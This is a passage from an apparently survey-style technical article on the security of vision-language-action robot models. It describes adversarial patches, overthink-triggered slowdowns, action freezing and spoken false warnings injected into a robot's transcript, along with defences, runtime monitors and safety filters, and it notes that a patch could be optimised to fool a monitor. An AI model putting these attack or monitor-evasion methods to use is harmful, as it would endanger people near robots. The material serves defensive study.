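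Nobody has shown that a printed patch can reliably steer an arm into a person, so an attacker who wanted to injure someone would probably choose a cruder method. Given the evidence, sabotaging a warehouse or a competitor's demonstration is a more plausible aim. The experiments are useful even if no one carries out such an attack, because they include random patches that weren't designed to cause failures and resemble everyday clutter. One of these patches cut FastWAM's success by a third.

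### How well can a model resist?

The easiest defence is to clean up the image before the model uses it, but it barely works. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each image, the average failure rate fell only from 81% to 79% or 80%. Under the strongest compression that Han and colleagues tried, OpenVLA still failed 90% of tasks and $\pi_0$-FAST failed all of them.

Adversarial training helps more. The developer makes patches, adds them to training images and teaches the model to act as if they were absent. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies this to the vision encoder alone. The retrained encoder must represent a patched image much as the original encoder represented the clean one, and represent clean images as before. The rest of the VLA can then stay unchanged.

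In their patch-removal study, Wu and colleagues tested adversarial training of the policy's backbone against new patches made by the same method. The patch stayed in view throughout, and the hardened policy took over one or five chunks after the attack began to take effect.

| | Long tasks | Second group of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 21.4% |
| Hardened policy from 0.4 s | 48.7% | 85.7% |
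| Hardened policy from 2 s | 21.8% | 45.2% |
| Hardened policy with no attack | 90.0% | 97.8% |

Without an attack, the original policy succeeded in 93.3% and 96.7% of tasks, so hardening did not clearly reduce performance in normal use, though each figure rests on about 30 episodes per training run. Hardening also adds no computation while the robot works. Training with ordinary image distortions gave no protection. Waiting 1.6 seconds longer to switch to the hardened policy removed roughly half the benefit, which matters for any system that switches only after a runtime monitor raises an alarm. The paper doesn't test an attacker who optimises a new patch against the hardened policy.

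*Detect and Suppress* (2026) corrects the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the images or the trained weights.

Defences tested only against known patches can fail against new ones. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that covers every patch up to a set size. Its program covers one region of the image with a blank mask and runs the policy. It then adds a second mask in each possible position, running the policy again each time. If all these actions agree closely with the action from the first mask, the program accepts that first action. At least one of the second masks must have hidden the patch completely, wherever it was, so the accepted action is close to one that the patch could not influence.

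In simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ with this defence completed 91% of tasks under patch attacks, and 77% with every action certified. On a real arm, the patch lowered success from nine trials in ten to four, and the defence raised it to six, a difference that could easily be chance. Only three of the ten runs were both successful and fully certified. The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers agreement between actions, not whether the action is right or safe.
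- It lapses if the patch is larger than expected.
- Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that the program could refuse to certify up to half of all runs with no attack.
- The accepted action comes from an image with a region blanked out. If a person's hand is in that region, every comparison lacks the hand as well, and the program could certify a path through it.

The method also runs the model many times. With 64 masks, one of the settings in the paper, certifying an action takes at least 66 runs and at worst more than 4,000. Each run of $\pi_{0.5}$ takes 51 ms, so even 66 runs in sequence take 3.4 seconds, far longer than a robot usually spends on a chunk. Running many masked images at once would shorten this.

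## Can someone make a robot react too late, or stop it?

A robot pouring coffee has to tilt the pot back before the cup overflows. If the command to do so arrives half a second late, the coffee spills even though the command is correct. Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means a system's output is right, from availability, which means the output is there when someone needs it. Losing availability in an office program mostly means waiting, but in a robot it can injure someone, because the arm keeps following old commands, or holding whatever it has gripped, until new ones arrive.

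An attacker can take away a robot's availability in several ways:

- A slowdown, or latency attack, makes the model compute for longer, so its output arrives late.
- Action freezing makes the model output "no movement", usually on time.
- An induced protective stop uses a false alarm to make the robot halt, as it should in a real emergency.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts only slowdowns as latency attacks, because freezing and false alarms need no extra computation. The distinction matters for defence because limiting computing time does not stop an attack that freezes the robot.

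### When does a slower model make the robot late?

Most robots have some time to spare, so a slower model does not always cause a late action. Let $T$ be the time the robot normally needs to get from image to action, and $D$ the time it has. Suppose an attack makes one stage of the computation $A$ times slower, and that stage normally takes up a share $f$ of $T$. Gu and colleagues show that the robot then misses its deadline only if

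$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

For the humanoid in *$\zeta_0$*, $T$ is 212 ms and $D$, the duration of each chunk, is 480 ms. If each run starts when the current chunk does, the robot runs out of actions once an attack makes the whole computation take about 2.3 times as long. An attack on a stage that takes a fifth of $T$ has to make that stage take 7.3 times as long.

The clearest link between slowdowns and accidents comes from simulated driving. Gu and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack that fills a car's camera images with phantom objects that the tracking program has to follow. Tracking became 454 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28 times slower. The simulated car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. Delay may not explain all of these crashes, because the attack also made tracking much less accurate. In a later test, the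 tracker's accuracy score fell from 57 to 1.

### Can a sign make the model reason for too long?

A vision-language model that writes out its reasoning generates one token at a time until it produces an end marker, so longer answers take more time. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) lengthened the answers by placing readable text in the camera's view (*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*). The attacker they assume cannot inspect the model's internals or change its instructions.

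The team first measured which kinds of text made one model, Gemma 3, write long answers. A search program then recombined parts of the most effective texts. To save time, it evaluated most candidates using the first 32 tokens of the model's answer, which predicted the ranking of the full running times fairly well. The team tested the four best texts on 3,000 new road images, with three models instructed to give a one-sentence driving decision. They also printed a text as a sign and placed it about 1.9 m from a camera on a small robotic vehicle. The table shows how many times longer the models took with the text than without it.

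| Model | Optimised texts, road images | Random text, 100 road images | Printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 | 0.97 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11 | 1.04 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.25–6.96 | 1.01 | 2.03 |

The random text made almost no difference, so the content of the text matters. The size of the slowdown is less certain. One optimised text made Gemma 3 almost 17 times slower on the 100 images used for the random text, but no optimised text caused a slowdown of more than 7 times on the full set.

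Han and colleagues did not measure the effect on a robot's task. The vehicle in the printed-sign test stood still, and a slow answer counted as a successful attack regardless of the decision. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with random text in view and 47.7 seconds with an optimised text. A robot that kept rolling at 0.5 m/s while it waited would travel about 20 m further in the extra time. But a model that needs 8 seconds without an attack is far too slow to produce action chunks and could only serve as a planner. The danger would then depend on what the faster layers do while they wait for it.

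An attacker can also slow a model down without readable text. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered up to 5% of an image, using only the length of the model's finished answers to guide the changes. Response times rose by 48% to 293% on four open models and by 82% to 129% on commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The team used ordinary photographs and optimised each one separately. A robot's camera rarely sees the same image twice, so the method would need to work across many views before it threatened a moving robot.

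### Which models can an attacker slow down?

Planners that generate text of variable length and VLAs that reason in words before they move are the most exposed. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* examines one such VLA, DeepThinkVLA, which generates a chain of reasoning before each action chunk.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests how changes to a model's chain of reasoning affect the robot's actions, not its speed, but a longer chain would delay the chunk of actions that follows it. OpenVLA also generates tokens, but only seven per action, so there is little to lengthen.

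A flow or diffusion action head is harder to slow down because it runs a fixed number of refining steps. A misleading image can change the movement but not the number of steps. Gu and colleagues report a similar case, an attack on object detectors that always output a fixed number of candidate objects. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracking program that used their output had more objects to follow, and the strongest attack made the whole system up to 13.5 times slower. The survey describes no latency attack on an action head, so the claim that fixed steps make one harder to slow down is inferred from how these heads work and from the detector results.

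Some newer VLAs give up part of this protection to save time. *AC^2-VLA* (2026) presents a model that skips layers, ignores parts of the image and reuses earlier results when the scene allows, which makes it 1.79 times faster. An image that defeated these shortcuts could remove the speedup. Gu and colleagues report that attacks on other networks with such shortcuts have brought back nearly all the computation the shortcuts were meant to save. This is another reason to plan for the slowest run rather than the average one.

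### How does an attacker freeze a robot?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, looked for images that make a VLA do nothing, whatever the instruction. OpenVLA has a token that means no movement, and other models have a marker that ends the action sequence. With white-box access, the team changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels to make the model likely to output that token or marker. They optimised each image against 20 instructions at once, repeatedly swapping in synonyms that made the model less likely to freeze, so that the image was optimised against the hardest wordings.

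On images from LIBERO, the attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and $\pi_0$ in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. Images optimised against a single instruction worked in only 2.5% to 20.1% of cases.

The result for $\pi_0$ probably doesn't show that an attacker can freeze a flow head in this way. Wang and colleagues write that the model signals the end of its actions with a marker. That fits the token-based $\pi_0$-FAST, but the original $\pi_0$ has a flow head and no such marker.

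The team argues that a frozen robot stays frozen because it keeps seeing the same image. This holds only while nothing else in view moves, and they did not test a changing scene or a real robot. They also point out that people can mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task, which delays help if it has stopped in a harmful position.

### How can a false alarm stop a robot?

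*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 98.3% for attacks that halt a robot with short spoken warnings, a figure cited by Gu and colleagues. The study simulated the decisions of a home robot. Its model receives a picture of the room, a task and a transcript of what the robot's microphone picks up, then chooses one of 25 actions, including "stop". The attacker adds a false warning to the transcript, for instance by playing it through a hidden loudspeaker.

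The table shows how often four models from 2025 chose to stop when the team used the six most effective warnings.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 70.0% | 38.3% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 43.3% | 29.2% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 79.2% |

The 98.3% figure is for one model and three different warnings. Steinberg and Gal's introduction links it to longer conversations, but the highest rate of stops in the tests with longer conversations was 87.0%. Across all the warnings and defences they tried, a single warning stopped the models in only roughly 2% to 14% of cases.

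Different warnings probably work better because the models treat them as independent evidence of an emergency. But they all come from one attacker, so they are not independent in the way that warnings from separate sensors could be. Warnings about hazards that should have been visible in the picture rarely worked, which suggests that the models partly checked them against the scene. Removing Qwen3-VL's safety training hardly changed how often it stopped, so the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

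Steinberg and Gal did not test a physical robot, and they acknowledge that someone close enough to hide a loudspeaker could often just unplug the robot. A more serious case is an attacker who breaks into an online speech-recognition service and halts every robot that uses it.

### What can limit the damage?

A cap on computation ends the model's work after a set number of tokens or steps. Software has to enforce the cap, because a model can ignore a request to reason briefly. The cap also has to apply before the heavy computation starts. Gu and colleagues describe a defence against SlowTrack that restricts how many objects enter the tracking step. Together with measures that remove likely phantoms, it cut the share of 50 ms deadlines missed from 100% to 0.7%. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy, so the car would get its information on time, but that information could still be wrong.

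A token cap can also cut off a useful answer. In the 47.7-second example, the model wrote 714 tokens, at about 15 a second, before it named an action. A cap of 150 tokens would have ended the answer after about 10 seconds, before the model gave a decision. The robot would then need another way to choose what to do.

A watchdog timer is a separate clock that the control program must reset whenever a new output arrives. If the output is late, the timer runs out and another controller takes over. The time limit is a compromise between false alarms and slow reactions. Suppose a robot runs its model four times a second and one run in 10,000 is too slow for ordinary reasons. A watchdog that reacts to the first late run would interrupt the robot about every 42 minutes. Waiting for a second late run would make false alarms much rarer, but an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel another 12.5 cm on old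 commands.

A simple watchdog does not detect action freezing, because a "no movement" command still arrives on time and resets the watchdog's timer. A second check is needed to detect that the robot has made no progress on an unfinished task. Some pauses are correct, such as waiting for a person to move their hand, so this check can also raise false alarms.

When the model misses a deadline, the fallback controller determines what the robot does next. The fallback might only slow the arm, since an abrupt stop can cause harm, and it should not depend on the model or graphics card that has just failed. With a safe fallback, a delay that would have caused a collision only makes the task take longer. But if the fallback always stops the robot, an attacker can stop it by causing a missed deadline. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that losing a robot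 at a critical moment can be as serious as a hazardous action.

### Does a robot that stops easily invite attacks?

A robot that stops at the slightest sign of danger is safer around people but easier to halt on purpose. Steinberg and Gal measured this trade-off by testing models with seven sets of instructions. When the instructions treated all audio as trustworthy, the five most effective warnings stopped the models in 67.6% of cases on average. Telling the models to distrust all audio lowered this rate to 11.7%, but they then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Distrusting all audio is therefore a poor choice for a robot working near people, because a false stop usually does less harm than a missed warning.

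Telling the models to become cautious instead of stopping lowered the average to 24.2%. The attacker still interrupted Gemini 3 Flash's work in 53% of cases, in which the model stopped, raised a false alert or merely acknowledged the warning. After repeated false alerts, the people supervising the robot may also learn to ignore them.

Safety functions outside the language model have the same problem. *Not an Accident* (2026) describes an attack on a humanoid with a safety filter, a layer that changes or blocks movements that would break a safety limit. The attacker gives the robot an extra task that is harmless in itself, but doing it puts the robot in a position from which the filter blocks its original task. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the filter to find such a task, but does not have to tamper with the robot.

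Better control over who can trigger a stop would ease the trade-off. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking a speaker's identity before the words reach the model, and keeping safety decisions out of the language model where possible, though they did not test either measure. An identity check would also block a stop command from a visitor whose sleeve is caught in the gripper, because the visitor's voice is not registered. A physical stop button works for anyone within reach, and an attacker has to be there in person to misuse it.

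## What can stop an unsafe action in time?

A stop button depends on someone pressing it, so engineers also build protection into the robot, in layers that work at very different speeds. Asking a person a question takes seconds. A runtime monitor typically gives a new score each time the model runs, a safety filter checks every command, and limits in the motor controllers act within milliseconds. The fast layers can stop an arm that is already moving towards a hand, but they use much less information about the task than the slow ones, which can consider details such as which bowl is safe in a microwave.

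### Asking before acting

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The wrong choice could start a fire. Their method, KnowNo, makes a language-model planner ask a person when several options remain plausible. A planner can be confidently wrong, so KnowNo first calibrates its confidence with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one:

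1. The developers collect $N$ example situations and label the correct next step in each. Ren and colleagues use 400.
2. For each example, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
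4. The developers choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. This score is $\hat q$.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with at least 30% confidence. If the model gives the plastic bowl 48% and the metal one 41%, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the plastic bowl gets 85%, the robot keeps only that option and acts.

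The set then contains the correct option with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, however unreliable the model's confidence is. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. To be 99% sure that the error rate is at most 15% with the set they did draw, they have to calibrate for a rate of about 11%. For tasks with several steps, the score comes from the step where the model had least confidence in the correct option, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

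In some of the remaining errors, only one option passes and it is wrong, which is dangerous because the robot then acts without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. It therefore covers hallucinated plans of a familiar kind, but it can hide data bias. An average error rate of 15% could mean 10% in nine homes out of ten and 60% in the tenth. An attacker who chooses the situation breaks the assumption about distribution. KnowNo also can't help during a movement, when there is no time to ask a question.

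### Can a monitor warn early enough?

A runtime monitor computes a score from what the robot has observed and done so far, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a monitor's false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm at any point, and its detection time as the average time it takes to raise an alarm in failed runs. A lower threshold brings earlier alarms but more false ones.

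*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that reads a VLA's internal activity. Across different tasks, this activity tended to move into the same region when the robot was failing. A small network learns to recognise that region from successful and failed runs, adding less than 1 ms each time the VLA computes an output. On simulated tasks not used in training, the better version of the monitor had a ROC-AUC of about 78%, meaning that it scored a failed run higher than a successful one in about 78% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor caught some state hallucinations, including runs in which OpenVLA missed the object but went on to the placing movement.

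Failed runs are expensive to collect, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained failure monitors on successful runs alone in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). Their best-performing score measures how much the current observation differs from the training data, and took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step to compute. An earlier method that samples 256 possible movements took 1.45 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s to travel over 70 cm. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms.

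A monitor of this kind detects unfamiliar situations, which aren't necessarily dangerous. When the real arms handled a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, many of the scores that Xu and colleagues tested flagged most runs, including successful ones. These alarms are partly useful against data bias because they mark scenes that the training data did not cover, but such scenes occur every day in a home. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a vision-language model to filter out harmless deviations.

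Different signals also catch different failures. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), has one detector for erratic movement and another for smooth movement that makes no progress. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines an accurate signal with an earlier but less accurate one. Even so, recent scores on new tasks are modest. *FIERCE* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 69.3% on held-out tasks, compared with 65.4% for the method of Xu and colleagues.

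Papers disagree on how early these alarms come. *SAFE* compares its alarms with when people judged that a run had gone wrong, and concludes that it can potentially detect failures before they happen. *ActProbe* (2026) states that SAFE cannot detect a failure until it occurs. ActProbe itself uses only the action chunks and reportedly raises alarms before a failure is visible. Sentinel does not try to predict failures. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, which a monitor would need to do to prevent a collision.

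### When is an alarm worth acting on?

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an alarm leaves the robot time to do anything useful. The researchers saved the full state of a simulation at the end of each action chunk. They then returned to these states and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. The robot either carried on or followed a fixed recovery script, in which it froze, put down whatever it was holding, backed away and started again.

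OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. In 32 of those failures, neither response gave the robot an even chance of success from any saved moment. In the other 34, the last moment with an even chance came at a median of step 64 of 220, or 3.2 seconds into the task. A simple monitor that measures how long the gripper has barely moved raised an alarm in 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133, more than three seconds later. The monitor's slowness is only part of the problem, because the chance to recover ends so early that even a randomly timed alarm would usually come too late.

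False alarms have a cost too. If every alarm makes the robot stop and start the task again, the monitor saves time only while its false-alarm rate stays below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta + C}.$$

- $p$ is the share of runs that fail, and $d$ is the share of those failures that the monitor catches.
- $T_f-t_d$ is the number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early, and $c$ is the cost of one step.
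- $\Delta$ is the cost of an unnecessary reset, less the steps it cuts short.
- $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count a reset as one unit and a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. By that measure, even a monitor that caught every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. The gripper monitor's limit was 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Its total in these units was higher than that of a rule that stopped every run at step 168 regardless of what was happening. Their version of SAFE, tuned for 5% false alarms, produced 26.5% on new tasks, though it was worth using in some tests where the robot failed more often.

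This calculation counts only lost time, and every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. If each failure also did harm equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the gripper monitor's limit would rise from 1% to about 11%, and its false alarms would be worth tolerating. A broken glass may well be worse than a reset, and an injury certainly is, but it is hard to make the alarm always come early enough.

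Acting on a false alarm can also cause a run to fail when it would have succeeded. *MOON* (2026) tests an agent that follows written directions through simulated buildings. Its monitor missed 43.7% of failures on one benchmark and raised false alarms in 13.0% of successful runs, above the 10% target. Among the runs the monitor interrupted, the recovery it triggered rescued about 44% of those that would have failed and spoiled about 45% of those that would have succeeded.

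Monitors are least dependable against an attacker. *SAFE* and the study by Xu and colleagues report tests on ordinary failures, such as missed grasps, slips and moved cameras. An adversarial patch can produce a failure unlike any of these, and the attacks on ACT showed that a dangerous path can look much like a normal one. Someone with access to both the policy and the monitor could also search for a patch that changes the movement while keeping the monitor's score low.

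### Training a policy to be careful

Developers can also try to make unsafe actions rarer, which adds no delay while the robot works. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use constrained learning. The robot practises by trial and error, earning a reward $r_t$ for progress and incurring a cost $c_t$ for each safety violation. Training looks for

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le b,$$

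where $b$ is the cost the developers will accept. The usual way to solve this is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight that rises for as long as the average cost exceeds $b$. On long tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cumulative cost than the best earlier method, with task success up by 3.85%.

The limit applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause an occasional severe violation. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such soft penalties because they tend to leave some violations or make the robot overly cautious. Its method estimates the region from which the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards progress inside that region and a return to safety near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this cut cumulative cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.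 *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to predict future safety costs during training, so the policy could learn the model's optimistic bias.

Another option is to train policies on collision-free demonstrations. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 of these, some around simulated hands holding objects. Policies trained on varied examples took safer paths but still often failed their tasks.

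This kind of training addresses data bias more directly than the other two hazards, because it supplies the experience of danger that ordinary recordings lack. It reduces hallucinations only in situations like those it covers. Zhang and colleagues report that the learned caution carried over to various unfamiliar conditions, but this does not show whether the policy would withstand an adversarial patch optimised against it after training.

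### Correcting each command

A safety filter based on a control barrier function checks a command just before the robot carries it out. The barrier function $h$ is a quantity that stays positive while the robot is safe. For a gap $g$ between the arm and a person, and a safe distance $d$, it can be $h=g-d$. The filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where the gain $\alpha$ sets how quickly the arm may use up the remaining margin. If the person stands still, the gap shrinks at the arm's approach speed $v$, and the rule becomes

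$$v \le \alpha\,(g-d).$$

With a safe distance of 0.1 m and a gain of 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.8 m/s when the measured gap is 0.5 m, and at up to 0.2 m/s when the gap is 0.2 m. At 0.1 m it has to stop. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it, so the arm can often continue its task along a slightly different path.

Now suppose the reading is 200 ms old and a hand has been closing the gap at 1.6 m/s since then. The hand has covered 0.32 m, so the true gap is 0.18 m and the rule would allow only 0.16 m/s. The filter still permits 0.8 m/s, five times as much.

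A fresh reading would not be enough, because the rule assumes the person is standing still. Subtracting the hand's speed changes the limit at 0.18 m to $0.16-1.6=-1.44$ m/s, so the arm would have to retreat at 1.44 m/s or faster. Even at the original gap of 0.5 m, it would have to retreat at 0.8 m/s or faster. If the arm can't move away that fast, no command satisfies the rule, and the robot needs some other safe response.

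Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested such a filter on $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names an object that the robot should not touch, and a detector and a depth camera locate it. The filter wraps the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper, wrist and forearm in five more, and keeps the robot's ellipsoids away from the object's. A simple image-tracking method follows the object as it moves. The table averages six conditions, including one in which the object stayed still. AEGIS, an earlier filter introduced in *VLSA* (2025), guards only the gripper end of the arm.

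| | Object disturbed | Robot touched object | Task success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.6% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

"Disturbed" means that the object moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been. The filter cut contacts by three quarters with little change in task success. Checking a command took at most 2.2 ms in 99% of cases on an ordinary laptop processor. In a small test on a real arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

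Over a quarter of simulated runs still disturbed the object, partly because of errors in locating it. In the condition where the object moved furthest, the rate was 22.4% with tracking and 18.4% when the filter received the object's exact shape and position, so most of the remaining disturbances there had other causes. The mathematical guarantee assumes a motionless object and continuous control, and neither assumption holds for the real filter. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm. When no command satisfies the rule, the robot carries out the policy's original command.

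The moving objects travelled at only 0.05 m/s, about a thirtieth of walking speed. In a separate test, Agarwal shifted the object after the filter had located it. The filter kept 82% of its benefit after a 2.5 cm shift but only 28% after a 5 cm shift. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 5 cm in 31 ms, which is shorter than one of this robot's control steps.

Filters can also act earlier, while the action head is still refining noise into a movement. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier rule into that process. On a benchmark with objects to avoid, it reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success, better than a filter that corrects one action at a time. Planning the whole chunk around an obstacle should reduce the need for sudden corrections, but the chunk still can't account for changes that happen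 after the image it is based on was taken.

A barrier filter checks only where the arm is going, so it can stop an unsafe movement whether the cause is a hallucination, a shortcut learned from biased data or an adversarial patch. This works only if the filter's own estimate of the scene is right.

### Filters that learn what is dangerous

Distance is easy to write as a formula, but some dangers are not, such as a bag that is about to tear or a cup that is about to tip over. Latent safety filters learn to recognise unsafe situations in a model's internal encoding of the camera images. Cui and colleagues describe them as estimating the set of safe states directly from observations and keeping the policy inside it. In a common form, the filter computes a value for each encoded scene $z$:

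$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(F(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$\ell(z)$ is the current safety margin, which is negative once something has gone wrong, and $F(z,a)$ is the world model's prediction of the scene after action $a$. The value is the worst margin the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from now on. If a proposed action leads to a scene with a negative value, the filter replaces it with the safest action available, while the robot can still avoid failure. If a cup has begun to slide and no movement can save it, the value is already negative even though the cup is still intact.

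Someone still has to define the margin. *SafeDojo* notes that such methods usually rely on costs set in advance, which may not fit a new instruction. The predictions can also be wrong in the same way as a policy's. A filter built on a model as optimistic as Cosmos Policy would predict a way out where there is none. Latent filters can recognise more kinds of danger than a distance rule, but they are more exposed to hallucination, biased data and altered images.

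### Limits that do not depend on the model

The fastest safeguards work without interpreting the scene. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists springy actuators that absorb shocks, sensors that stop the arm on contact, artificial skin, caps on speed and torque, virtual fences that keep the arm inside a fixed area, and emergency stops. A speed or torque cap in the motor controller applies to every command, so a faulty command from the policy cannot exceed it.

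A simple model shows what a speed limit achieves. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, the peak force is

$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac1\mu = \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\text{hand}}}.$$

As an illustration, an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg hits a hand of 0.6 kg at 0.5 m/s, with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The peak force is about 99 N if the hand is free to move away. If the hand is resting on the table and can't move, $\mu$ is the full 4 kg and the force rises to about 274 N. Halving the speed halves both forces. The formula covers only the impact, so a torque limit or a contact sensor has to stop the motors from pressing on the hand afterwards.

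Lower speed also shortens the protective distance. In the earlier example with a separate sensor, halving the arm's speed to 0.25 m/s halves its braking time and cuts the distance from just under half a metre to about 27 cm. But each movement then takes up to twice as long.

These limits work against all three hazards, but only by making the movement gentler, smaller or shorter. They do not stop a robot from slowly and gently putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

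### When two layers make the same mistake

Two layers protect a person much better than one only if they fail at different times. The chance that both miss a hand is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{policy misses})\times P(\text{filter misses, given that the policy missed}).$$

If the policy and the filter each miss a hand 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if the filter misses half the hands that the policy misses, both miss it once in 200 cases. Testing the filter alone would show a 1% miss rate in either situation.

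Layers that share a sensor are likely to share errors. In Agarwal's test on a real arm, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. A cereal box in front of that camera would hide a hand from both. A printed patch might mislead the policy's vision encoder without affecting the depth measurement, but it could still confuse the detector that locates the hazard.

Layers that share part of a model are even less independent. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's own attention to guide a safety filter. This saves computation, but hallucinations and some adversarial patches are associated with misplaced attention, so the filter could miss a hazard at the same time as the policy. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can make a prediction and the action based on it fail together. A monitor that reads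 the policy's internal activity has a similar weakness, but it can still help if that activity changes recognisably during a failure.

Laser scanners, contact sensors and torque limits fail for different reasons than cameras do. This is a strong argument for at least one safety layer that doesn't use the policy's images, even if that layer is cruder.

### Is a simple layer enough?

One view is that robots should rely on a simple safety layer that engineers can certify, because nobody can predict everything a large model will do. A speed cap, for example, has few states to test and works the same way in every setting. It is also quick to compute. Li and colleagues warn that when milliseconds count, a slow safety check can make a correct decision useless.

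The opposing view is that such a layer can be certified and still miss the danger. A robot can obey the same speed limit whether it carries a knife with the blade against its own arm or points the blade at a child. A force that only bruises when applied by a padded gripper can cut when applied by a blade, which concentrates it on a tiny area. Distance rules can also forbid too much. Agarwal notes that a strict keep-out zone doesn't suit tasks in which the robot has to touch the hazard. A robot also has to come close to someone to hand them a cup or help them put on a sleeve. Cui and colleagues therefore use separate tasks to test whether a robot avoids collisions and whether it recognises dangerous instructions.

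A robot that treated every object as a knife would not need context, but its movement would be severely restricted. Raising the safe distance in the barrier example from 0.1 to 0.3 m would cut the permitted speed at a gap of 0.5 m from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s and stop the robot from reaching anything within 0.3 m of a person.

The two approaches can work together if a slow model chooses the rule and a fast layer enforces it. Agarwal's filter already does this, taking more than a second to name the hazard and about 2 ms for each later check. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work by Brunke and co-authors that applies barrier functions to constraints derived from the meaning of a scene. For the knife, the slow model could set a larger safe distance and a rule about where the blade may point, and the fast layer would apply both to every command.

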